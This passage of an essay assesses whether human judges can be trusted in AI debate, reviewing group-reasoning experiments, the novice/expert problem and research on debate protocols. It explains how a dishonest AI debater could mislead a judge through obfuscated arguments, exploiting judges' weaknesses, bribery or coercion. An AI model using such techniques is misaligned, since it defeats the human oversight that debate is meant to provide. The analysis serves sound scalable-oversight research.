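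In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied when discussion helps or harms a group. People first estimated a quantity on their own, such as the diameter of Neptune or the population of Madagascar, and said how confident they were. They then talked with a few others for two or three minutes and estimated again, without having to agree. The researchers compared the average estimate before and after each of the 969 discussions.

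In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Silver said that a group's average estimate improved after discussion only about 55% or 60% of the time, although groups became more confident about 90% of the time. The best sign that discussion would help was what the researchers call collective confidence calibration, in which members with better first estimates are also more confident. Silver explains that when people cannot tell who knows most, they listen to whoever seems surest. The group improves if that person also has good judgment, and otherwise it may get worse.

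With the Linda puzzle, by contrast, people accepted the right answer even from someone who was unsure of it. Listeners could check the answer themselves, so they could ignore how confident the speaker sounded. A listener who hears two estimates of Neptune's diameter has little else to go on. Some group members may have had good reasons for their estimates, but calibration predicted success, which suggests that much of the gain came from trusting the right people.

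### True or false

A two-sided question is closer to the choice that the judge in an AI debate makes. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 University of Pittsburgh students to judge whether statements from a set of 32 were true or false. Half of the statements were mostly facts about politics, and half were claims by politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The students first said how likely each statement was to be true. Then they voted in groups of five, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. In some sessions, the groups could exchange text messages for up to three minutes before voting.

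The researchers classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of the students got it right at first, and as hard if fewer than 40% did.

| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat | Individual votes right, chat | Group decisions right, no chat | Group decisions right, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

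Chatting doubled the groups' success on hard statements but made them worse on easy ones, even though individual votes improved on both. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussing an easy statement may create doubt and confusion. But majority voting can explain most of the pattern without any confusion, because it makes a group more accurate than its members when most people are right and less accurate when most are wrong. If five people vote independently and each is right 77% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, which is exactly what the silent groups achieved. If each is right 33% of the time, the majority is right only 20% of the time, close to the 22% in the experiment.

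Group members no longer voted independently after chatting. Between 65% and 70% of the groups that chatted voted unanimously, compared with 15% to 20% of the silent groups. Five people who all vote the same way are about as accurate as one person, and the accuracy of the chatting groups' decisions was within two percentage points of that of their members' individual votes. Chatting therefore removed both the benefit of voting separately on easy statements and the harm on hard ones.

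The individual votes are therefore a better measure of what people learned from the discussion. Their accuracy rose by 4 points on easy statements, 5 on medium ones and 11 on hard ones, and from 52% to 60% overall. These gains are real, but 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

The messages suggest that the gains came more from facts, and from who supplied them, than from weighing arguments. Every group that chatted about whether the first modern Olympic Games took place in Rome correctly answered that they did not, and one member remembering Athens is enough to get this right. PolitiFact had rated true a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales, but no group that chatted about it got it right. In one complete chat about the false statement that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen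 since 2007, four members each announced that they had said or thought "true", and nobody gave a reason.

Groups exchanged more facts and arguments about the harder statements, but the share of messages containing a fact or an argument did not predict whether the group was right. A group was about 27 percentage points more likely to be right when the members who talked most held the right view, and the same was true of the members who had been most confident beforehand. Once the researchers took this into account, the number of members who had started with the right view made little difference. Replies to other members were associated with better decisions on statements of medium difficulty and worse ones on easy statements, so back-and-forth may sometimes help. These are correlations within one experiment, and the researchers coded messages by type, which does not measure how good the arguments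 were.

### Judging news stories

People often cannot check a news story against a fact they remember, so they have to judge how plausible it is. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) showed 111 students four stories and asked how likely each was to be true, on a scale from 1 to 6. One false story claimed that Covid vaccines contain formaldehyde, which it linked to tumours, and the other claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. The two real stories were about a version of Nutella containing marijuana and the harm done by reusing surgical masks. The students then discussed two of the stories in groups of three, for six minutes per story, and wrote down their own arguments about the other two before rating all four again.

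The researchers reversed the scale for the false stories, so that a higher score always meant a more accurate rating. For false stories that students had discussed, accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35. For those they had written about alone, it rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be due to chance. Accuracy on the real stories fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15, which could also be due to chance.

Discussion may have made people more suspicious as well as more discerning. On the original scale, which rated how likely each story was to be true, the average rating fell from 3.14 to 2.78 for false stories and from 3.30 to 3.15 for real ones. The gap widened from 0.16 to 0.37 points, so people became a little better at telling them apart. Carbone and colleagues note that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, while only factual evidence can convincingly prove it.

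The paper gives two replies to the concern that discussion simply made people stricter. The first is that students who had discussed stories in a group became more accurate on the next false story, which they considered alone. Their accuracy rose from 3.72 to 4.17, while students who wrote alone first did not improve. General suspicion could have carried over to the next story as easily as insight, but order had no such effect on the real stories, which counts somewhat against suspicion as the explanation. The second reply is that, of the 45 students whose partners had rated the false story more accurately than they had, 30 became more accurate after the discussion, while only 16 of the 44 with less accurate partners became less accurate. If people had merely conformed to their partners, the two numbers should have been closer.

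That asymmetry is the experiment's best evidence that the students were evaluating arguments, but it would also appear if discussion made everyone more doubtful of false stories, whatever their partners thought. Two false stories and two real ones are too few to tell which explanation is right. A debate judge has to compare two opposing cases, and being more suspicious of both would not help.

### Facts that nobody mentions

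In a hidden-profile task, the members of a group together have all the facts they need, but no single member does. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. Anna has eight strengths and Ben has four. All four people know all of Ben's strengths, but each knows only two of Anna's, and no two people know the same ones. Each person therefore knows of four strengths for Ben and two for Anna, and prefers Ben. If they share everything they know, they will see that Anna has twice as many strengths.

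Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985, asking groups to choose among candidates for student body president. They and later researchers found that groups often miss the best candidate because members spend most of the discussion on facts they all know. Silver similarly says in the Wharton interview that groups listen to widely held ideas and neglect expertise that only one member has. The task meets three of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions fairly well, since people can usually follow a list of strengths, but it fails the fourth because nobody knows enough to see that there is a better answer to argue for.

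When groups do solve a hidden-profile task, they do so by pooling facts. Such tasks do not test how well people evaluate arguments, so neither success nor failure on them is much evidence about human judges. In an AI debate, both debaters may know all the relevant facts, and the one arguing for Anna has a strong incentive to list her eight strengths. Debate should therefore do better than ordinary conversation on these tasks, provided that the judge believes the list.

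### Whether the theory explains the failures

Defenders of the argumentative theory can reply that it predicts discussion will fail in some groups. When people already agree, they produce arguments for the same side and nobody has a reason to examine them, so the group becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Defenders can also say that discussion fails when members care more about winning than about being right, citing Mercier's point that a dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives, such as gaining from more accurate beliefs.

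Hidden-profile tasks fit the first prediction well, because the researchers divide the facts so that everyone agrees on the wrong candidate before the discussion starts. The reply is much less convincing for the invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, which individuals judged correctly 61% of the time. If groups of four formed at random, only about 16% of them would have started out unanimous, and the rest would have had someone arguing for the right answer. Yet half of the groups' answers were wrong. The groups must often have disagreed, and the students had no obvious reason to want a wrong answer, but a dissenter would have lacked a counterexample.

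The Pittsburgh experiment came close to meeting both conditions. The students earned money only when the group was right, so they shared an interest in accuracy. The silent groups were unanimous at most 20% of the time, which suggests that most of the chatting groups also began with members on both sides. Yet the chatting groups got more than half of the hard statements wrong.

In the news experiment, the groups' starting positions made no detectable difference. Of the 37 groups, 24 began divided about the false story they discussed, nine began by rejecting it and four by believing it. Five of the 12 students in those last four groups judged the story false afterwards. Under the theory, we would expect such groups to become more convinced of their mistake. Twelve students are too few to refute the theory, but their results offer little support for the idea that disagreement matters most.

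The theory's defenders could fairly point out that individuals improved on average in nearly all of these studies, including those on estimates and political statements. The theory also does not imply that discussion always finds the truth. But people improved much more when someone could show that an answer was right. After ten minutes of discussion, 84% of the French visitors could solve a logic puzzle that 12% had solved before, while three minutes of chat moved the American students' votes from 52% to 60%.

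AI debate is designed to produce disagreement, and its judge can have a stake in accuracy even though training rewards the debaters only for winning. Debate can therefore meet the theory's conditions for the judge. The Pittsburgh groups also met those conditions, but they were still not reliable on statements that nobody in the conversation could prove.

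## Judges who cannot recognise a correct argument

Premise 4 is that people's skill in evaluating arguments extends to questions they could not have settled alone. AI debate needs this to be true, because a judge who could settle the question would not need the debaters. Laughlin and Ellis counted it among the conditions of demonstrability that people who lack the right answer can recognise it when someone proposes it. A judge may fail to do so for at least five reasons:

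1. The judge lacks the concepts. Someone who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, cannot tell whether a statement about "left adjoints" is true.
2. The judge lacks the facts and has no way to check them. A juror may understand everything two eyewitnesses say and still not know which of them to believe.
3. The judge could check any one step of the argument, but not all of them. A proof can run to thousands of pages.
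4. The expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning that the expert cannot fully put it into words. An experienced physicist may sense that one way of setting up a problem will get messy, and be right, without having an argument that a layperson could assess.
5. People do not agree on what counts as correct. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another.

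The puzzles that groups solve well involve none of these difficulties, so success on them is weak evidence for premise 4. Irving and Askell treat the premise as an open question. They note that expertise in one field often fails to carry over to another, but suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments might. They hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. However, researchers need questions with known answers to check whether someone is a superjudge, and AI debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

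### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses a problem close to the debate judge's, long before anyone proposed AI debate. He asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Scientists can assess a colleague's claims by comparing them with their own beliefs, but Goldman assumes that the layperson has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to rely on them. The layperson therefore loses most of the coherence check that Mercier and Sperber's listeners use.

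The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. Others, such as Tyler Burge, hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that this principle does not help when two experts disagree, since the novice cannot believe both.

Goldman's solution is to learn more about the speakers. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed, and someone describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the description until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. A juror can likewise find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is, without having any opinion about the crime.

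Experts need a different kind of check, because their claims depend on knowledge rather than eyesight. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) lists the five kinds of evidence that Goldman proposed. The table applies them to a debate between two copies of one AI system.

| Goldman's evidence | Debate between two copies of one system |
|---|---|
| One expert rebuts the other's arguments better | The judge can observe this |
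| Other experts agree with one side | More copies of the system would not be independent |
| People qualified to assess experts vouch for one of them | Any assessment applies to both copies |
| One expert has a bias or something to gain | Training rewards both copies for winning |
| One expert has been right more often in the past | Both copies have the same record |

The judge therefore has to rely almost entirely on how well each side answers the other. A novice listening to experts argue can tell when one of them contradicts himself, ignores an objection or changes the subject, but will find it much harder to tell whether their answers are correct.

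Levy thinks that skill in rebuttal only shows who is familiar with the issue and good at arguing. In disputes about climate change, for example, he expects well-prepared debaters to outperform experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. This objection is weaker against AI debate, where the two sides are about equally skilled. If one side keeps giving better answers, a likely explanation is that its position is easier to defend. But a false position can also be easier to defend to a particular judge, and the judge still has to tell a sound rebuttal from a smooth one.

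Levy's other objection concerns agreement among experts. Goldman holds that additional experts add weight to an opinion only if they did not just adopt it from one another. Levy replies that scientists rely on one another all the time, and that an outsider would need expertise in the field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that just counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's independence principle is not true in general. Even if Coady is right, a judge could learn little by polling more copies of the same AI system, because a mistake from their training would probably appear in all of them.

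In an earlier paper, *Due deference to denialism* (2017), Levy accepts Mercier and Sperber's account of group reasoning but draws a lesson from it that is awkward for AI debate. He argues that science succeeds because it organises critical discussion among many researchers, and that outsiders benefit by deferring to the result rather than weighing the evidence themselves. People tend to overrate their own reasoning relative to a group's. Levy speculates that this is useful inside a group, where it sustains dissent, but it may encourage outsiders to think they can assess the evidence as well as scientists can.

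Levy argues that people's checks on whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning stop working once a question becomes political, because the scientific claim itself then makes the speaker look hostile to one side. He cites evidence that among American conservatives, those with more scientific knowledge and better reasoning skills are more likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change. But these people had a side to defend, and a judge without one might use the same skills better.

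Sperber, a co-author of the argumentative theory, has also described a limit on how well listeners evaluate arguments. In a 2010 paper on what he called the guru effect, he argued that readers often judge a statement profound because they have failed to understand it. Obscure writing would normally count against an author, but if the author has a great reputation, readers may take the difficulty as a sign of depth and look for an interpretation that justifies their trust. They cannot check whether an argument is coherent if they don't know what it means, so they rely on trust in the person making it.

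Two copies of one system have the same reputation, so the guru effect would not automatically favour either of them. But a judge who knows that both debaters are far more knowledgeable than the judge might give more credit to the one whose incomprehensible statements sound more impressive. If such a statement is empty, the opponent could point that out. Researchers could also instruct judges to ignore anything they don't understand, but this would penalise an honest debater whose point really is difficult.

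### Narrowing the dispute

A debate judge has one advantage over Goldman's novice, because the debaters can keep breaking up their disagreement until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. Similarly, Irving and colleagues point out that a beginner who cannot assess a Go program's move can let two copies of the program play on from it and then count the score.

To try this with people, they built a website for a game in which a judge must decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Two debaters can see the photograph, but the judge cannot. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. They can say what they like and draw rectangles to show the judge where things are, but each can reveal only one pixel, and the revealed pixels are the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie.

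In Irving and Askell's example, the photograph shows a puppy. Red says it is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue says it is a cat and marks part of the same ear, which looks pointed when seen alone. Red answers that if the ear were pointed, part of the head would be visible at a certain spot, where there are only bricks. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks end, and marks a rectangle that is all one colour. Blue resigns. Each lie had committed Blue to another claim about a smaller part of the picture, until one pixel could have exposed the lie.

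Even if each side can reveal only one pixel, the judge can learn about others, because Alice can say what colour a pixel is. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he admits that she is right. But if neither side could reveal any pixels, a liar could describe an imaginary cat consistently for as long as the debate lasted, and the judge would be no better off than in a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

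In informal play, the honest debater usually won. Irving and Askell are cautious about this result because human liars give themselves away in ways that an AI system might not. For example, a judge could ask each side to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for a person who is inventing the picture.

Narrowing a dispute can even help a judge who lacks the concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they argue until they disagree about a single inference, which in simplified form runs:

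1. Every free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. Nothing has more than one left adjoint.
4. There cannot be two different free functors.

The debaters agree on the first three statements, and Alice says that the fourth is false. The judge does not need to know what a functor is to see that she is wrong. The same reasoning shows that if someone is the eldest child of the mayor, the town has only one mayor, and nobody has more than one eldest child, then only one person fits the description. Alice can't reject an earlier statement instead, because she said that the fourth was the first mistake.

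Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand. The syllogism experiments are a reason for caution, because students often accepted invalid conclusions about familiar things such as writers and actresses. Unfamiliar words might reduce the influence of prior beliefs, but they also make it harder to notice when a debater uses one word in two senses.

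Arguments are harder to narrow when the conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are not sure that this gives the right result unless the pieces combine simply, such as by addition. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The judge would then have to reason about probabilities, and even experts in reasoning did badly when they compared explanations of a probability problem.

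Random processes cause a different difficulty. Suppose Alice claims to show a typical result of tossing a fair coin a thousand times, and presents a thousand heads. Bob cannot show that any particular toss is wrong, because any single toss could be heads. He can point to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a revealing statistic like this always exists. In a complicated simulation, Alice could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

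### When the judge misunderstands the question

Irving and Askell's informal expert debates show that narrowing can fail from the start. The first debate was about whether P and BPP are probably equal, or roughly, whether random numbers let computers solve some problems quickly that they otherwise couldn't. To keep judges from noticing hesitation or tone of voice, the experimenters minimised interaction with the one layperson present and planned to show other laypeople only the transcript. Even the layperson who was present believed the liar.

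The cause was that the judge had misunderstood the question. The precaution against accidental clues had left the honest debater little chance to notice this, and even the best reply to an opponent is of little use if the judge is answering a different question.

The second debate was about how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether a circuit built from "and", "or" and "not" has any input that makes its output true. Red, who was lying, said a quantum computer could do this in roughly *N*² steps for a circuit with *N* inputs. Blue said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially, which for a hundred inputs makes it vastly larger than the 10,000 that Red's formula gives. The judge, who could ask questions throughout, asked what the terms meant and whether the algorithm had to be fast for every circuit or only for most.

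Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. After several detours, they disagreed about Red's algorithm. In quantum mechanics, each possible state has an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of that state. Blue quoted Wikipedia to establish that the probabilities must add up to one, then showed that after one step of Red's algorithm they did not. Red answered that the algorithm corrects the amplitudes after each step. Blue replied that the laws of physics must also hold before the correction, and the debate reached its word limit.

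Everyone who judged this debate correctly identified the liar. A person could check the deciding point without understanding quantum computers, although the judge still had to accept how amplitudes and probabilities are related. We can't tell from one debate whether the judge's questions led to this result, especially since the topic had also changed. Nobody has proved how fast quantum computers can solve this problem, so the answer that counted as correct was only the shared opinion of the two debaters.

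### Flaws that nobody can find

In all these examples, the honest debater knows where the lie is. In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. They had tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. The online workers they first hired as judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano therefore chose people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them.

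Barnes and Christiano also changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from using certain tricks. To counter evasive answers, they made each side state explicit claims, one of which the debate would pursue. To counter debaters who later changed the meaning of their words, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question that copy. In the experiments, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate played the role of the copy.

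They had no fix for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which ones. In the simplest case, the argument has *N* steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks *m* different steps at random has an *m*/*N* chance of finding the flaw, so ten checks of a 1,000-step argument find it 1% of the time.

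Ten successful checks should hardly reassure the judge either. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If ten randomly chosen steps turn out to be true, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.7%. The judge would have to check about 890 steps to bring it down to 10%.

It may seem odd that a liar could build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano show how with an example from logic. Suppose that *F* is false, and choose some unrelated statement *A* that is 50% likely to be true. The liar makes two claims:

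1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*, so one of them must be false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and logicians count the second as true because it applies only when *A* is true. Someone who can't find out whether *A* is true can't tell which claim is wrong.

The liar can support the first claim with another uncertain statement *B*, by asserting "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true". When *A* is true, both assertions are true. When *A* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. Doing the same for the second claim gives four statements, one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements. An honest opponent who has to choose one branch to attack in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance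 of reaching the false one.

The liar looks for a claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, the liar either is defending something that happens to be true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were using.

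This may look suspicious, and in their simplest example it does. RSA-2048 is an enormous number whose factors nobody has published. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a mathematical test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the honest proof.

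Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody finds an error, that is good evidence that there is none. In the physics debates, the honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine them. Two had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge saw a complicated argument that one debater said probably contained no mistake and the other said probably did.

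A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument was misleading in this way. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be tacit. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach will become messy but be unable to justify this to the judge. Barnes and Christiano therefore think that debate is better suited to knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples. Today's AI systems learn much of what they know from such patterns.

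An honest debater may also be unable to write out a complete argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument can be short in terms an AI system can check but far too long in terms a person can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that it had been too optimistic to hope that a short path through an enormous argument would be enough. In the original mathematical analogy, the debaters have unlimited computing power and debate can settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano say that when the debaters' computing power is limited, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, for which one side can write out a proof short enough for a judge to check directly with the help of some random choices.

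Obfuscated arguments are a problem for premise 4 even if Mercier and Sperber are completely right about evaluation. A judge who never misjudged a step would still be fooled, because almost every step is true. In a comment on Ngo's post, William_S suggested that an AI system could hardly manipulate people who judged each step of a mathematical proof separately, and that debate might work if other arguments could be split up in the same way. Splitting protects the judge against a misleading step, but the judge still doesn't know which of a thousand steps to check.

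In his reply to Yudkowsky, Ngo accepted that debate would eventually fail, and obfuscated arguments suggest where that might happen. Debate can help judges assess an argument that is too long for them to check alone, provided that the debaters can find its flaws or the argument would still be correct with a few steps missing. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

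### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each of these claims is.
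3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that is simple enough for the human judge to decide.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimate turns out to be wrong in the direction she named. The points grow so quickly from round to round that one late success outweighs everything before it. If Bob lies about a true answer, he must either return to the truth or contradict the judge at the end, and Alice earns points either way.

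Suppose instead that Alice gives an obfuscated argument with 1,000 claims, one of them false. Bob does not know which, so he rates each as 99.9% likely to be true. If all the claims have to hold and he treats them as independent, he gives the conclusion only about a 37% chance. He can therefore doubt the conclusion without identifying a bad claim. To exploit his estimates, Alice would need to know which are too high or too low, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using computation comparable to hers. Her guesses about his errors are then no better than chance, and she gains almost nothing by lying.

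The proof assumes that the judge decides the simplest claims correctly and can see what follows from a set of claims with given probabilities. A judge who consistently found pessimistic claims improbable, for example, would break this requirement, and Alice could exploit the bias because she chooses the claims. The proof also assumes that the debaters have similar abilities and access to the same knowledge, since a much stronger Alice could hide flaws from Bob. Finally, an honest Alice must know the right answers to the smaller claims.

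The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A proof in which every step is necessary is unstable. If it has 1,000 steps, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. By contrast, if a judge goes with the majority of five independent pieces of evidence, each 99.9% reliable, the judge will be wrong in only about one in a hundred million cases.

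Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. But people would then need to recognise whether the evidence is independent, and Levy argued that outsiders usually cannot do this. If no stable argument exists, the protocol still discourages Alice from lying, but an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true answer. The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments partly by preventing some correct arguments from winning.

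### When debaters should admit ignorance

Giving up on a question is acceptable if the judge knows it has happened. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, if they can show that it is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska cancels out. This gives debaters an honest position to argue for when people don't agree on what counts as correct.

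It can also work for questions that would take too long to settle. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, have 100 moves to show who would win a board game. Alice can claim that 100 moves are too few. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If she survives, she has shown that the debate was too short to decide the question. Irving and Askell add that when a question is undecided, people can usually stay safe by doing nothing until they know more, though this would not help a driver whose brakes have failed.

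A judge could guard against obfuscated arguments by refusing to accept any long argument that would collapse if one step were wrong. This would stop the dishonest debater but also exclude honest arguments of the same form, including most long mathematical proofs. Researchers could count how often debaters admit ignorance and notice if they did so too often for debate to be useful. They would find it harder to notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob could not persuade the judge of it.

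## Debaters trained to win rather than sincere discussants

Premise 5 is that people still evaluate arguments well when training has made the debaters as persuasive as possible. The group experiments could not test this because their participants were mostly students and festival visitors trying to solve a puzzle, and nobody had trained them to win.

### A group member and a debate judge

| | Member of a discussion group | Judge of an AI debate |
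|---|---|---|
| Earlier work on the question | Has usually tried to answer it | Often has not |
| Speakers' honesty | Most say what they believe | One may be defending a falsehood |
| Speakers' goals | Usually the right answer | Winning the verdict |
| Questions | Can interrupt at any time | Depends on the rules |
| Opposition | Missing if everyone agrees | Present whenever the answers differ |
| Social pressure | Majority, friends, confident members | No group to please |
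| Choice of arguments | Often the first that comes to mind | Whatever works best on the judge |

Some of these differences help the judge. There is no majority to go along with, and debaters who give different answers have a reason to object to each other. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), debaters who could both profit from the same outcome would instead have an incentive to keep quiet about each other's mistakes.

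The judge's task is also harder because a debater with a false answer has no reason to give it up. Someone who defends a wrong answer in a group is usually just mistaken and may give it up on hearing a good explanation, and the rest of the group can treat that change of mind as evidence. The instructions for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) require each one to argue its claim until the end, so the judge never sees the wrong side concede.

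Group members have also usually worked on the problem before they discuss it. In the experiments by Claidière and colleagues, some people who had already struggled with the Linda puzzle needed only a hint to solve it. A judge who has never tried the question has to learn from the debaters what is difficult about it. Asking questions can help, and some experiments let the judge comment during the debate and decide when it ends, but one of the two debaters has a reason to give misleading answers.

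The most important difference is how the speakers choose what to say. An AI system can write many replies and use the most persuasive one, which *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares to picking the best speech from a team of speechwriters. Training by debate has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever won in earlier rounds.

### Searching for what the judge will believe

In his comments on Ngo's post, Yudkowsky's case against relying on human judges is mainly about this search. He imagines an AI system that outputs English sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100 by how good, valuable and useful they seem. He expects this method to fail even if the system doesn't take control of the rating button and cares only about the rating of its next sentence.

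His reason is that people's ability to recognise good arguments evolved against human persuaders, and is reliable only up to a certain intensity of search for arguments they will rate highly. The system is useful only if it produces sentences that people rate more highly than those a human would write, which means it searches harder for high ratings than any human does.

Yudkowsky compares this to early search engines. Web pages that used the word "omelet" often were more likely to have omelet recipes, so ranking pages by how often they used the word worked well at first. Then spammers began filling pages that sold Viagra with the word "omelet". Counting the word stopped working well once people wrote pages to rank highly rather than for their own reasons.

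He also gives a mathematical version. Let *V* be the real merit of an argument, *D* the judge's error and *U* = *V* + *D* how good the argument seems to the judge. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected merit of an argument that seems as good as *u* is

E[*V* given *U* = *u*] = *u* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*))

If merit and error both have a variance of 1, an argument that seems to be worth 3 has an expected merit of 1.5. If the variance of error is 10 instead, an argument that seems to be worth 11 has an expected merit of only 1. About one argument in 2,200 would seem that good, so a speaker would have to search for it.

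An expected merit of 1 is better than the average of 0. In this simple model, a harder search gives the judge better arguments on average, though the judge overrates them. But Yudkowsky worries that the judge's errors may vary much more for some kinds of argument than for others, and that a search for high ratings will lead to the kinds with the most variable errors.

An invented example shows how this can make a harder search harmful. Suppose that merit always has a variance of 1, and that the judge's error has a variance of 1 for ordinary arguments but 100 for the one argument in a thousand that exploits a weakness of the judge. A speaker who thinks of ten arguments and uses the most impressive will almost always choose an ordinary one, with an expected merit of about 1.1. A speaker who searches through a million arguments will find about a thousand that exploit the weakness, and the most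 impressive of these will seem far better than any ordinary argument, though its expected merit is only about 0.3.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could find and guard against such weaknesses in advance. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly writes to one part of a computer's memory until a protected bit nearby changes. Someone who didn't know about this physical effect could read the program and not see why it would work. The human brain is also complicated and poorly understood, so he thinks a strong enough search would almost certainly break a human judge in ways people can't understand.

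The argument is convincing about what would happen in the limit, but it is less useful for predicting when judges will start to fail, because Yudkowsky does not estimate how strong the search would have to be.

### Whether debate is as fair as Go

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the post, objected to the comparison between debate and Go. In Go, people know the rules and can count the score, and they need a program only to search through possible games. For debate to work the same way, people would already have to recognise good arguments and need help only finding them.

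Steiner argued that if people have weaknesses as judges, the search will find those too. Researchers could try to repair the weaknesses, for example by giving judges computer assistants, but that would require bringing people's judgments into line with the standards those people would want to judge by. He thought this repair would be "doing all the alignment work", and debate would only be a search for whatever people approve of.

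Steiner also pointed out that no move in Go can change the board so that the opponent can no longer win, but a debate might include such a move. If one side persuaded the judge early on that everything the other side says is a trick, even a perfect reply might not help. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* lists more extreme possibilities, including a debater who finds a "bug" in the human judge and one who resorts to bribery or coercion.

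Rafael Harth asked whether this matters if researchers train debaters only on physics and mathematics and eventually ask them for a provably secure plan for aligning AI. Steiner replied that deciding what counts as "aligned" is a moral question. Even if people agreed on a written definition, he was unsure whether debate could establish that a system met it, because a debater might still win by arguing in a way people would consider cheating. He said watching debates between superhuman litigators might convince him.

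Ngo was more interested in using debate to compare possible training methods and approaches to AI research. He expected that many techniques would produce safe systems and that the hard part would be finding them.

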